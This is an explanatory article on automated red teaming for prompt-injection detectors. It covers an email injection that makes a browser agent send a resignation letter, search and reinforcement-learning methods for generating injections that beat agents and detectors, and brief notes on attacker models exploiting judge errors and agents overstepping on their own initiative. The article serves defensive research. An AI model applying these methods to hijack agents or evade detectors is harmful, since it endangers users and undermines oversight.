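# Automated red teaming for training and testing security detectors for AI agents

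## What does a security detector for AI agents do, and what makes an example hard for it?

In automated red teaming, a program, usually a language model, searches for attacks that succeed against a system. Developers of AI agents run these searches before release and use the successful attacks to train and test security detectors. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools such as a browser, an email client or a terminal. A security detector works separately from the agent's own judgement. It scores inputs, outputs or proposed actions, and flags or blocks suspected attacks.

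Most of these attacks are prompt injections, meaning text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions against those of its developer or user. An injection is indirect when the attacker hides it in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input to make the model give help that its rules forbid. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that this difference matters for defence. An agent can refuse a jailbreak, but the user has done nothing wrong when the agent meets an indirect injection, so it has to ignore the injected passage and still use the rest of the document to finish the job.

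Since before language models existed, operators of spam and malware filters have retrained them on the samples that slipped through, because spammers and malware authors change their product once a filter starts catching it. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew offensive replies, which gave 18,444 failures without anyone writing the questions by hand. The chatbot was not an agent, and the classifier judged the replies rather than being the system under protection, but developers now run recognisably the same loop against agents.

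### From an email to a tool call

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated search found against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions addressed to the agent. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the instructions as authoritative, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

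A detector could have stopped this at four places. The earliest is the incoming content, which it can check when the email tool returns the message, before the text enters the agent's context. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) calls this the easiest defence to deploy, since a small classifier can screen every tool output without any change to the agent or its model. But a detector here has very little information. Only one of the fifteen detectors Liu tested could take the user's request as an input, so the others had to judge the email without knowing that the user had asked for a holiday notice.

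An output detector reads the text an agent produces at each step. He and colleagues describe a step as a pair of this text, which may be reasoning or a reply, and a set of tool calls. The detector could be a trained classifier or a few lines of code that look for a social security number in the reply (Perez and colleagues give both as examples of a judge). In the resignation case, it might catch the problem if the agent's text began to discuss leaving the company.

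A detector on proposed actions reads each tool call before it runs, such as a call to send an email, including its address and body. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that checks both incoming content and proposed actions. A probe scans tool results and adds a warning to the agent's context when something looks like an attempt at hijacking. A second classifier then examines each potentially harmful action using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the tool results so that injected text can't reach this classifier directly. The design is appealing for the inbox example because a request for an out-of-office reply doesn't call for a resignation letter, whatever the email contained.

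Checking late, when the agent acts, has some experimental support, but the argument for it rests more on the design logic. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, trained classifiers on submissions to the first phase of a public Microsoft challenge, in which people attacked an email assistant, and tested them on submissions to the second. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of real cases caught) and is at most 1. The classifier that predicted whether a message that had got past the defences would trigger a tool call scored 0.053. The one that predicted whether a tool call, once made, had the destination the attacker wanted scored 0.939. But most of those tool calls did have that destination, and a classifier that nearly always answers yes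 will get a high F1 on such data. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, is not inflated by this imbalance. On that measure, the destination classifier reached only 0.625, against 0.704 for the tool-call classifier.

The remaining place for a detector is inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. A small classifier called a probe can learn to detect signs of an attack in them. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from someone else usually lacks. Liu cites Fomin, who trained such probes on 18 datasets and found that they separated attacks from harmless text less well on a dataset left out of training.

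### Training a detector and training the agent

OpenAI used the resignation attack mainly to train the agent to ignore such instructions. The company says records of successful attacks also help it improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model, but the new component it shipped was a retrained agent. Much of the strongest evidence on automated red teaming also concerns training agents to resist attacks, so applying it to detectors requires care.

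Success means something different for an attack on a detector than for an attack on an agent. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for detectors, counts an attack as successful when the detector classes it as harmless, whatever happens afterwards. He et al. count an attack as successful when the agent carries out the attacker's task, and they define attack success rate (ASR) as the share of attacked task runs that end this way. An attack can meet the first criterion without meeting the second. In the Microsoft challenge data, Hashmi et al. found that 46.80% of submissions got past the defences but triggered no tool call, while 0.72% achieved all of the attacker's goals. A collection of attacks that beat an agent may therefore contain many that an ordinary detector would easily flag, and a collection that beats a detector may be mostly harmless to the agent.

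Detectors and agents also have different jobs. A detector has to sort inputs into two classes, while an agent has to resist the injection and complete the user's task. He and colleagues warn that a badly designed training reward can teach an agent to abandon the task whenever the data looks suspicious. According to Liu, methods that train a model to ignore instructions in data do not depend on recognising an injection, so findings about detectors do not apply to them. Some lessons probably hold for both detectors and agents, since both learn from examples, but an experiment on one can at most justify repeating it on the other.

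### Scores, thresholds and rare attacks

A typical detector gives each input x a score s(x), often between 0 and 1, and its operator picks a threshold t. The detector flags x when s(x) is at least t. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Raising the threshold never increases either rate.

Anthropic's figures for its action classifier illustrate the trade-off between blocking safe actions and missing dangerous ones. A fast first filter, tuned to err towards blocking, wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions. Adding a slower second check of the actions it flagged cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The dangerous set held only 52 actions, so 17% is about nine of them. The set consisted of cases where an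 agent overstepped on its own initiative, so the miss rates are weak evidence of how often the classifier would miss an injection.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes whether a detector tends to rank attacks above harmless inputs from whether it makes acceptable allow-or-block decisions under a limit on false positives. A detector can rank passably and still be useless at a threshold an operator would accept. Liu tested PIGuard, an openly available detector. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, which was enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. When Liu set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless outputs raised an alarm, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections.

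Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent service processes 1,000,000 inputs, and assume for illustration that 100 of them are attacks. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of the attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real.

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
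|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

If a fraction p of inputs are attacks, D is the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is pD / (pD + (1 − p)F). When p is one in ten thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless F is tiny. Among a million inputs, improving detection from 95% to 100% would catch five more attacks, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms. *PromptShield* (2025) likewise argues against evaluations that weigh the two kinds of error equally, because most inputs are benign and keeping false positives low therefore matters more. Shire and Kim calculated how the share of real alarms changes with the attack rate for a detector they had trained, which had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary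 test data. That share would be 89.3% with 90 harmless inputs for every 10 attacks, but 7.0% with 999 harmless inputs for every attack.

Agents make this worse because one task involves many inputs. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool outputs, and its errors are independent, a task that reads twenty of them has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The harm depends on what happens after an alarm. In the deployments Liu models, the user loses the task. Anthropic's system returns the blocked action to the agent with a reason and lets it try another way, so most false alarms lead to one retry. It stops for a human after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

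### Which examples are hard

The threshold also helps define which examples are hard. A hard attack is a real attack that the current detector misses or barely catches, with a score s(x) below the threshold t or just above it. A benign look-alike is a harmless input that resembles an attack and is easy to flag by mistake, with s(x) above t or just below it. Both labels depend on the detector and its threshold setting, so retraining may make some hard attacks easy and some easy ones hard.

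An example's difficulty also depends on how far its score is from the threshold. If the score is slightly on the wrong side, an operator can correct the result by moving t a little, at the expense of some errors on other inputs. If it is far on the wrong side, the detector needs a different scoring function, which in practice means more training. Liu gives an example from a simulated banking task. The user asks the agent to change a password, the tool returns a short confirmation that the password has been updated, and PIGuard gives that confirmation a score of 1.00, so no useful threshold lets it through. The confirmation looks nothing like an attack to a human reader. What matters is whether it resembles an attack in the features the detector has learned, so a developer can't reliably find look-alikes by imagining what might seem suspicious.

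Some false alarms are easier to predict, because people who work on security write about attacks and use the same vocabulary as attackers. Shire and Kim found that a simple word-based detector gave a score of 0.850 to a request for help writing instructions that would protect a legal research tool from hijacking. The strongest of their own detectors still flagged roughly a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections.

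Training a detector on harmless prompts that resemble attacks can greatly reduce its false positives, at least on look-alikes of the same kind. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on two attack datasets and tested it on NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts full of suspicious-sounding words. The detector flagged 65.2% of them. Adding NotInject examples to the training data reduced this to 0.6%, but F1 on one of the attack datasets fell from 0.770 to 0.730. However, the added examples and the test prompts came from the same small collection. Shire and Kim added 419 purpose-written look-alikes to the training data of their strongest detector. False positives on similar inputs fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but those on prompts from public collections barely changed (31.4% to 31.0%).

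### The attacks that training can cover

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks found against it or against an earlier version of it. The usual way to write the aim is as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(a ∈ A) L( f_θ(a(x)), y ) ]

Here x is an ordinary piece of content, such as an email, and a is one way of turning it into an attack, such as inserting a passage. A is the set of all such ways considered. The model f has adjustable parameters θ, and the loss L is large when its response to the attacked email a(x) is far from the right answer y. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging attack in A, and the outer minimum is the smallest average of those worst losses over many emails that adjusting θ can achieve. For a detector, y is the label "attack", while for an agent it is finishing the user's task and ignoring the injection. A detector also needs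 a second term for its loss on untouched harmless inputs, because otherwise it could reach the minimum by flagging everything.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) traces early adversarial training to work on image classifiers by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 and Madry and colleagues in 2017. With images, a researcher can define A, the set of allowed attacks, in advance, for example as every picture whose pixels differ from the original by no more than a fixed amount. Nobody has a comparable definition for the emails that might hijack an agent. In practice, A is limited to the attacks a search program can produce, and the maximum is the most damaging attack the search found.

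He and colleagues train agents only on successful attacks that their search generated. Each training example is a triple (the user's task, the attacker's task and the injected text), included only if the search generated the text and the agent carried out the attacker's task in a trial run. An attack that the search never generated contributes nothing to the loss. The trained model may still resist it, because models generalise, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. On testing, Perez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a search that finds no failures is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases it tested. Wallace and colleagues report that, in training, models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited dataset and remain open to adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to how the defended system behaves.

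## How can a program search for attacks on an agent?

An indirect prompt injection combines five choices. The attacker has a goal, such as a resignation letter sent in the user's name, and the user has given the agent a task. The attacker puts text in some place the agent will read, and that text has a strategy and a wording. An attack strategy is the way the text works on the agent, for example by claiming that the user's task is already finished. If G, U, P, S and W are the sets of options for goal, task, place, strategy and wording, the search space is a subset of their product:

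A ⊆ G × U × P × S × W

It is only a subset because some combinations do nothing. For example, text hidden in a bank statement can't affect a task in which the agent never opens the statement.

The simulated environments that researchers use have few attacker goals, user tasks and places to insert an attack. AgentDojo, for example, has 97 user tasks, which form 949 pairs with attacker goals, and it marks the spots in emails, files and calendar entries where an attacker could insert text. But an attack can be worded in far more ways. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models write in) allows 10^100 different texts of twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, so almost every method described here has a language model write or rewrite the candidate attacks.

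Developers usually fix the goals, tasks and places in advance and let the program search over strategy and wording. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) also automated the choice of goals. They asked a language model for a list of 200 varied goals, each with a criterion for success, and trained a second model to write attacks for them. They did this because, in earlier work, asking a model for attacks produced varied but weak ones, while training a model on a success score produced strong but nearly identical ones. Even so, a longer search over wordings won't test a goal or place that is missing from the list.

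### The loop

Most of the methods repeat four steps. The program proposes an injected text for a given attacker's goal, user's task and place to insert the text. It inserts the text into a sandbox, a simulated environment with an invented inbox or bank account, and runs the agent on the user's task. A judge decides whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The program then uses the verdict to choose or revise its next proposals. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) took this design from fuzzing, an older way of testing software in which a program generates many inputs and looks for the ones that cause a failure.

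In AgentDojo, the judge is code that inspects the environment after the run. It might check whether money left the account and whether the right amount went to the attacker's recipient. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) note in *PISmith* that this is a much harder test than the InjecAgent benchmark, which looks at a single decision by the agent.

The loop usually returns only one bit, success or failure. Nearly every run against a well-defended agent fails, and much of the difference between methods is in how they handle that.

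A developer who wants attacks on a detector can run the detector in the sandbox with the agent, so that an attack succeeds only if it works on the agent and evades the detector. The developer can also query the detector alone, without running the agent. This takes much less compute, and the detector's score shows how close a failed attempt came to evading it, but the texts found this way may have no effect on an agent. The searches below mostly target agents or the models inside them. They all keep the system under attack fixed and train only the attacker, if they train anything.

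### Sampling, trees and grids

In the simplest search, a language model writes n candidate attacks independently, and the program runs them all without revising any and keeps those that work. If each candidate succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 260 candidates, that chance is 93% when p is 1% and 23% when p is 0.1%.

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) reduced their own method, AutoInject, to plain sampling, with a budget of 260 agent runs for each pair of user task and attacker goal. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, sampling achieved the attacker's goal in 90.51% of pairs when the agent ran on GPT-4.1-nano and 17.36% when it ran on GPT-5-nano. A high success rate against a weak target is therefore very little evidence of a search's quality.

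An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Yin and colleagues report ASR@1, the success rate of a single attempt, and ASR@10, the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts works. Their attacker scored 24% on ASR@1 and 38% on ASR@10 against an AgentDojo agent running on GPT-5-nano. If every attempt had an independent 24% chance of success in every test case, ASR@10 would have been about 94%. The gap suggests that almost all of the attacker's texts work in some test cases but none work in most, so further samples from the same attacker would add little.

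Tree search uses failed attempts to guide later ones. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) introduced a version for jailbreaks called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). An attacker model rewrites each candidate attack in several ways, the program tries every rewrite, and a judge model scores how close each came to the goal. The program keeps the highest scorers as the next layer of the tree and repeats the process. He and colleagues used three starting points, three rewrites per candidate, a width of eight candidates and a depth of five layers, for a total of 250 attempts per task pair. PAIR, a simpler related method, follows a single line of rewrites in the form of a conversation.

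The survey *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) reports that TAP jailbroke models including GPT-4 with success rates of up to 80%. It does much worse at injections, where Yin and colleagues measured a success rate of 8% per attempt against GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent. Chen and colleagues say adapted jailbreak methods are weak at injections because they push a model towards general compliance, whereas an injection needs one particular tool call with the right arguments. A more compliant reply may be no closer to producing that call.

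Another risk of keeping only the top scorers is that they may all be variations on one idea. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that Mouret and Clune published in 2015, instead keeps the best candidate of each kind. The designer chooses some features and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. As described in *RainbowPlus* (2025), the program first fills part of the grid with random candidates. It then picks an occupant at random, changes it, scores the result and determines which cell it belongs in. The new candidate takes that cell if it is empty or if the candidate scores higher than the current occupant.

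Suppose the rows of the grid are attacker goals and the columns are strategies. The program keeps an attack that scores 0.3 with a previously untried strategy, even if the best attack elsewhere in the grid scores 0.9, and it can build on that attack later.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) brought this method to language models, with a grid for safety testing whose features included risk category and attack style. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that covers the same method, explains that each iteration begins when the program samples an existing prompt from the grid and, separately, the cell that the new prompt should fit. A mutator model then rewrites the prompt, the target model answers, and a judge model evaluates the answer. This approach assumes that a prompt that works for one kind of crime often works for another after small changes. The method also found hundreds of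 effective prompts in each of two other domains, question answering and cybersecurity. These prompts were given directly to a model and were not injections, but He and colleagues searched for injections with the same type of grid, using 31 generations of eight candidates.

The drawback is that someone has to define the cells, an objection Beutel and colleagues raise against Rainbow Teaming. This matters for security because two quite different strategies that share a label fall into the same cell, and the grid keeps only one of them.

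Monte Carlo tree search addresses the question of where to spend the next run. In general, as *Kov* (2024) describes it, the method repeatedly simulates future paths through a tree of choices and balances exploitation of promising branches against exploration of neglected ones. AgentVigil uses a light version, in which each node of the tree is an attack template and its children are rewrites of it. The program picks a template by a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form gives each node the value

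average score + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of trials and n is the number for that node. Take a template with an average score of 0.5 after twenty trials and another with 0.3 after two. With 22 trials in all, their values are 1.06 and 2.06, so the program tries the second, which it knows less about. A helper model then rewrites the chosen template by shortening it, expanding it, rephrasing it, combining it with another or writing something similar. The program tests the result on a sample of tasks and scores it by its success rate plus a bonus for beating tasks that no earlier template had beaten. Finally, it updates the trial counts of the node's ancestors.

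On AgentDojo, the benchmark's handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of task pairs against an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini. AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded on 63%, and ten rounds of search raised this to 71%. Better starting templates therefore accounted for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained, although search contributed nearly half of the gain in a separate test on web agents. On unseen tasks, the five best attacks succeeded on 65% of pairs against o3-mini, the model they were developed on, but on only 19% against GPT-4o, a lower rate than that of the handwritten attacks.

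Wang, Siu and colleagues also replayed their attacks with a detector added. They used an openly available classifier that the search had not been run against. On the set where the success rate had been 71%, it fell to 25%. This fits the earlier point that many attacks collected against an agent without a detector are easy for a detector to catch.

### Training the attacker

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Three systems, RL-Hammer, AutoInject and PISmith, train an attacker this way with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For one goal, the attacker writes a group of K candidates. Each runs against the target and gets a reward r, which in the basic version is 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO then compares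 each reward with the rest of the group to get its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the mean reward and σ the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose two of eight candidates succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the two successful texts more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and those of the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.58. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities, so that one lucky text doesn't change the attacker too much.

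If all eight candidates fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no training signal. Against a strong defence, all eight often fail. When one candidate in a hundred works, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success, and when one in a thousand works, more than 99% contain none. Yin and colleagues trained a plain GRPO attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned to resist injections. Across 13 text benchmarks, 5% of the attacker's attempts succeeded.

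RL-Hammer, introduced in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), gets round this by attacking a defended model and an easy target at once. A candidate attack that succeeds against both gets a reward of 1, and one that succeeds against only one gets a partial reward. The rewards in a group can then differ even when the defended model resists every attempt. Wen and colleagues also dropped a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, since an attacker doesn't need to preserve its other abilities.

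On the InjecAgent benchmark, an attacker trained only against Llama-3.1-8B, the easier model to attack, never succeeded against GPT-4o. An attacker trained against both models succeeded against GPT-4o in 98% of test cases, but in only 1% against GPT-5 and in none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer who changes an agent's underlying model may therefore have to train the attacker again.

PISmith keeps a single target and changes the update. When successes are scarce, plain GRPO copies the few it has, its outputs become alike, and it stops finding others. PISmith therefore adds a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out the attacker's choices are. The bonus applies only when entropy falls below a set level, because a permanent bonus would push the attacker towards random text. The second change multiplies the advantage of each success by

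γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1)(τ − r̄)/τ

whenever the mean reward r̄ is below a threshold τ. With γ_max at 5 and, for illustration, τ at 0.5, the two successes in the worked example would have their advantage tripled, from 1.73 to 5.2.

The multiplier has no effect on a group without a success, and finding the first successes seems to have been the main obstacle. In the ablation, 9% of single attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded with the multiplier alone, 57% with the entropy term alone, and 87% with both.

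These 13 benchmarks involve answering questions or processing documents, not operating tools. PISmith did less well against AgentDojo agents, with the 38% success rate at ten attempts on GPT-5-nano mentioned above. Yin and colleagues then added tasks from a second benchmark to the attacker's training, and the rate rose to 75% against the same agent. A developer who had stopped at 38% would have overestimated the agent's security, because the lower figure reflected the limits of the search.

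AutoInject gives failed attempts different rewards. It keeps a record of the best text found so far, x*, and shows it to a feedback model (GPT-4o-mini) alongside each new text x. The feedback model reasons about which is more likely to succeed and then answers 1 or 0. The probability it assigns to the answer 1 becomes a preference score between 0 and 1. The full reward is

R = α·r_sec + β·r_util + γ·r_pref

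where r_sec records whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, r_util whether it also finished the user's task, and r_pref is the preference score. The three weights are separate from the symbols in PISmith's formula, and the attacker can do without r_util if it can't observe the user's task.

If eight candidates all fail on both counts and their preference scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages run from −1.67 to +1.67. The attacker can therefore learn from eight failures. The weight γ doesn't affect these advantages, because it scales the numerator and the denominator equally. The drawback is that GRPO still produces full-sized advantages when the feedback model's preferences are close to random, say between 0.49 and 0.51.

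The comparison helps where successes are rare. Removing it lowered AutoInject's success rate on the banking tasks from 97.69% to 95.14% of pairs on GPT-4.1-nano, but from 36.57% to 25.00% on GPT-5-nano. Chen and colleagues also tested AutoInject against an evolutionary search with an equal budget. The two methods performed about equally against small open models, while on GPT-5-nano the evolutionary search reached 13.9%. Chen and colleagues wrote that search themselves because its designers hadn't released their code, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

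A graded signal can also come from the agent's behaviour. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, write down the sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal and measure how far the agent gets through it. An injection that makes the agent look up the account but not send the money therefore scores higher than one the agent ignores. Their attacker succeeded in 77.1% of cases on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, compared with 58.3% for the best automatic alternative they tried. The method needs a known path to the goal, which a developer testing its own agent can supply. Its advantage over scoring by a feedback model is that it measures steps the agent actually took.

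### Reusing strategies

A tree search starts from scratch on every new task, and a trained attacker stores what it has learned in parameters that often work against only one target. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, which stores what it learns as text in a library of strategy files. Each file describes one strategy and lists the tasks and models it suits, a general template, examples, and the conditions under which it is known to fail.

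For each new task pair, a router model reads short summaries of the strategy files in a library and selects three. An attacker model then has up to ten attempts to write a successful injection, using those files, a digest of what has worked on other tasks in the same batch, and the record of its own failed attempts on this task. After the batch, another model reviews the results, adds a file for any strategy the library lacks, widens the scope of strategies that worked in new settings, and notes repeated failures, so even a batch with no successes improves the library.

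Wang, Yin and colleagues built the library from 20 training samples in each of two benchmarks, using at most 1,600 agent runs against four models. They then tested it on nine models, several of which PIMiner was not trained against. The figures below are the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts achieved the attacker's goal.

| Target model | IPIArena (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) |
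|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

With so few cases, the last row represents a single success on each benchmark.

The memory appears to help. The library and the batch digest together raised average success at ten attempts by 19.8 points with one attacker model and 17.8 with another, compared with an attacker whose memory held only its attempts on the current task. The library also works outside PIMiner. When Wang, Yin and colleagues gave it to PAIR, with Gemini-2.5-Flash writing the attacks on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 14% to 52%.

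The comparison with trained attackers is less clear. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, PIMiner reached 53% and PISmith 38%, while against GPT-4.1-nano PISmith led by 81% to 63%. But Wang, Yin and colleagues took the PISmith figures from its own paper and didn't rerun it on their 30 cases. PIMiner's attacker was Claude Opus 4.7, which is far larger than the 4-billion-parameter model that PISmith trains, and GPT-5-nano was among the models used to build the library. The comparison also omits the 75% that PISmith reached with broader training data. The results do support the claim that a developer can reuse strategies from one target on the next without retraining. Wallace and colleagues pursue the same aim with GPT-Red by training one attacker against many defenders, which takes far more computing power.

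A developer of detectors can read through the library's files to see which strategies the search has tried, which is hard to do with an attacker model's parameters.

### What a search costs

Running the agent is usually the main expense, since one run may involve many calls to a large model. TAP and genetic search add calls to an attacker model and a judge model on each attempt.

| Method | Agent runs | What remains afterwards |
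|---|---|---|
| TAP | up to 250 per task pair | attacks for that pair |
| Genetic search on a grid | up to 248 per task pair | a grid of attacks for that pair |
| AutoInject | up to 260 per task pair | an attack for that pair, sometimes reusable on others |
| RL-Hammer | about 99,200 attempts in training | an attacker that writes new attacks on demand |
| PIMiner | up to 1,600 in training, then up to 10 per task pair | a strategy library |

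(RL-Hammer's figure is 310 training samples times eight candidates times 40 passes, and each attempt goes to two target models. These are InjecAgent's single decisions, which cost less than a full AgentDojo task.)

About 250 runs per pair is practical for a test. He and colleagues tested each of their finished agents on 40 task pairs, which takes about 10,000 runs per search method for each agent, and they fitted every attack to the agent being tested. For training data, applying TAP to the 560 pairs in their training set could take 140,000 runs, and would yield at most 560 attacks if the search stopped at its first success on each pair. By contrast, RL-Hammer and PISmith produced 4,282 and 7,132 successful injections while being trained on those same pairs against a model with 4 billion parameters. After training, an attacker whose single attempts succeed 24% of the time needs about four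 agent runs for each additional confirmed attack.

AutoInject uses reinforcement learning, but its computing needs are similar to those of the searches because it trains afresh for each pair. Its attacks sometimes work on other pairs. One recurring pattern worked on up to 70 pairs against Gemini-2.5-flash, and Chen and colleagues trace it to examples they had given the attacker at the start. AgentVigil's templates similarly influenced what its search found.

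Wang, Yin and colleagues put the cost of querying the target models while building PIMiner's library at about $20. They compare this with more than $100 for the roughly 10,000 queries that a trained attacker might need on a model such as GPT-5. The $20 excludes the attacker, router and digest models, which they assume the user already pays for through a subscription.

### When the judge is wrong

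All of these methods depend on the judge's verdicts, and errors do the most damage when real successes are rare. A 1% error rate can then produce more false successes than real ones, as with a detector's false alarms, and a search adds to them by producing more of whatever the judge rewarded. If the judge wrongly marks one of eight failed attacks as a success, GRPO gives that attack an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each real success in the worked example. The attacker learns to write texts that trigger the judge's mistake, whether or not they affect the agent.

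Scoring errors also affect other searches. When a failed attack is wrongly scored as a success, a tree search uses its next rewrites on that attack. In a MAP-Elites grid, a candidate whose score is too high keeps its cell until another scores higher, so it may keep out real attacks.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from the training of RL-Hammer, in which Wen and colleagues tried giving the attacker a small extra reward for putting its output in the required format. The attacker quickly learned the format at the expense of the attack, even when the extra reward had little weight. They solved this by giving the reward only if the format was right and the attack worked. Their judge was accurate, but the result suggests that an attacker readily shifts to an easier way of earning reward.

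How easily a search rewards attacks that didn't work depends on the kind of judge it uses. Code that checks whether the money moved is hard to satisfy by accident. No single check covers hundreds of different goals, so Beutel and colleagues asked a language model a yes-or-no question about each goal and used its probability of "yes" as the reward. Any text that raises that probability is rewarded, whether or not it achieves the goal. AutoInject's feedback model scores texts without seeing what they do to the agent, so Chen and colleagues adjust its weight during training to keep it from outweighing real outcomes once these appear.

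Judges also miss successful attacks. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, whereas AgentDojo is designed for agents that act at once. The benchmark has no user to answer, so a run that ends with a question counts as a failed attack, even though the attack could have succeeded depending on the answer. Such errors make the agent look more secure than it is and steer the search away from attacks that might have worked.

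If a detector is trained on the texts that the judge marked as successful attacks, any harmless texts the judge marked by mistake will teach the detector to raise false alarms on similar ones.

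## What changes when attacker and defender are trained against each other?

The searches described so far attack a fixed system. Once a developer has trained a detector or an agent on the attacks these searches find, most of those attacks fail, and the model can learn little more from them. In the formula for adversarial training, the most damaging attack depends on the model's parameters θ, so attacks collected against the old θ are no longer the most damaging for the new one. Joint training repeats the search as θ changes, with the attacker and defender learning either in turns or at the same time.

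This also helps the attacker, since GRPO needs groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. In groups of eight, more than 99% are mixed when the success rate is 50%, but fewer than 8% are when it is 99%. An attacker trained against a fixed, weak target may soon succeed almost every time and have little left to learn from. Training the target as well brings the success rate back down.

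### A classifier and a generator that take turns

In the simplest arrangement, one model writes texts and a detector classifies them. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the detector DuoGuard this way in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*. DuoGuard flags harmful text, such as hate speech, in English, French, German and Spanish. It isn't meant to detect prompt injections, though a developer could train a detector for them in a similar way.

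Deng and colleagues started with about two million labelled texts from public datasets, 81.4% of them in English. In each iteration, a generator with 8 billion parameters writes eight new versions of a seed text in a chosen language, under instructions to keep a safe text safe and an unsafe one unsafe. A classifier with 0.5 billion parameters then labels them. The researchers add the versions it mislabels to the training data and retrain the classifier from scratch on the enlarged set. They update the generator by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred text is one the classifier mislabelled, and the other is one it labelled correctly.

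Many of the seeds are safe, including medical and legal questions that contain sensitive words, so the generator also learns to write harmless texts that look harmful. These texts are useful for a detector, but an attacker trained against an agent wouldn't produce them because it gets no reward for harmless text.

The contest has this objective:

min_θ max_φ E_(x̃ ~ p_φ) [ −log p_θ(y | x̃) ] − β · KL(p_φ ‖ p_ref)

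Here x̃ is a new text, y is its label, and θ and φ are the parameters of the classifier and the generator. The KL term measures how far the generator's distribution p_φ has moved from its starting distribution p_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone, and that alternating updates converge to it for a suitable β. The proof assumes that each side can choose any probability distribution, which real networks trained on finite samples can't do.

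The equilibrium also promises less than it might seem to. In the proof, the generator's best reply to a given classifier is

p(x̃) ∝ p_ref(x̃) · p_θ(y | x̃)^(−1/β)

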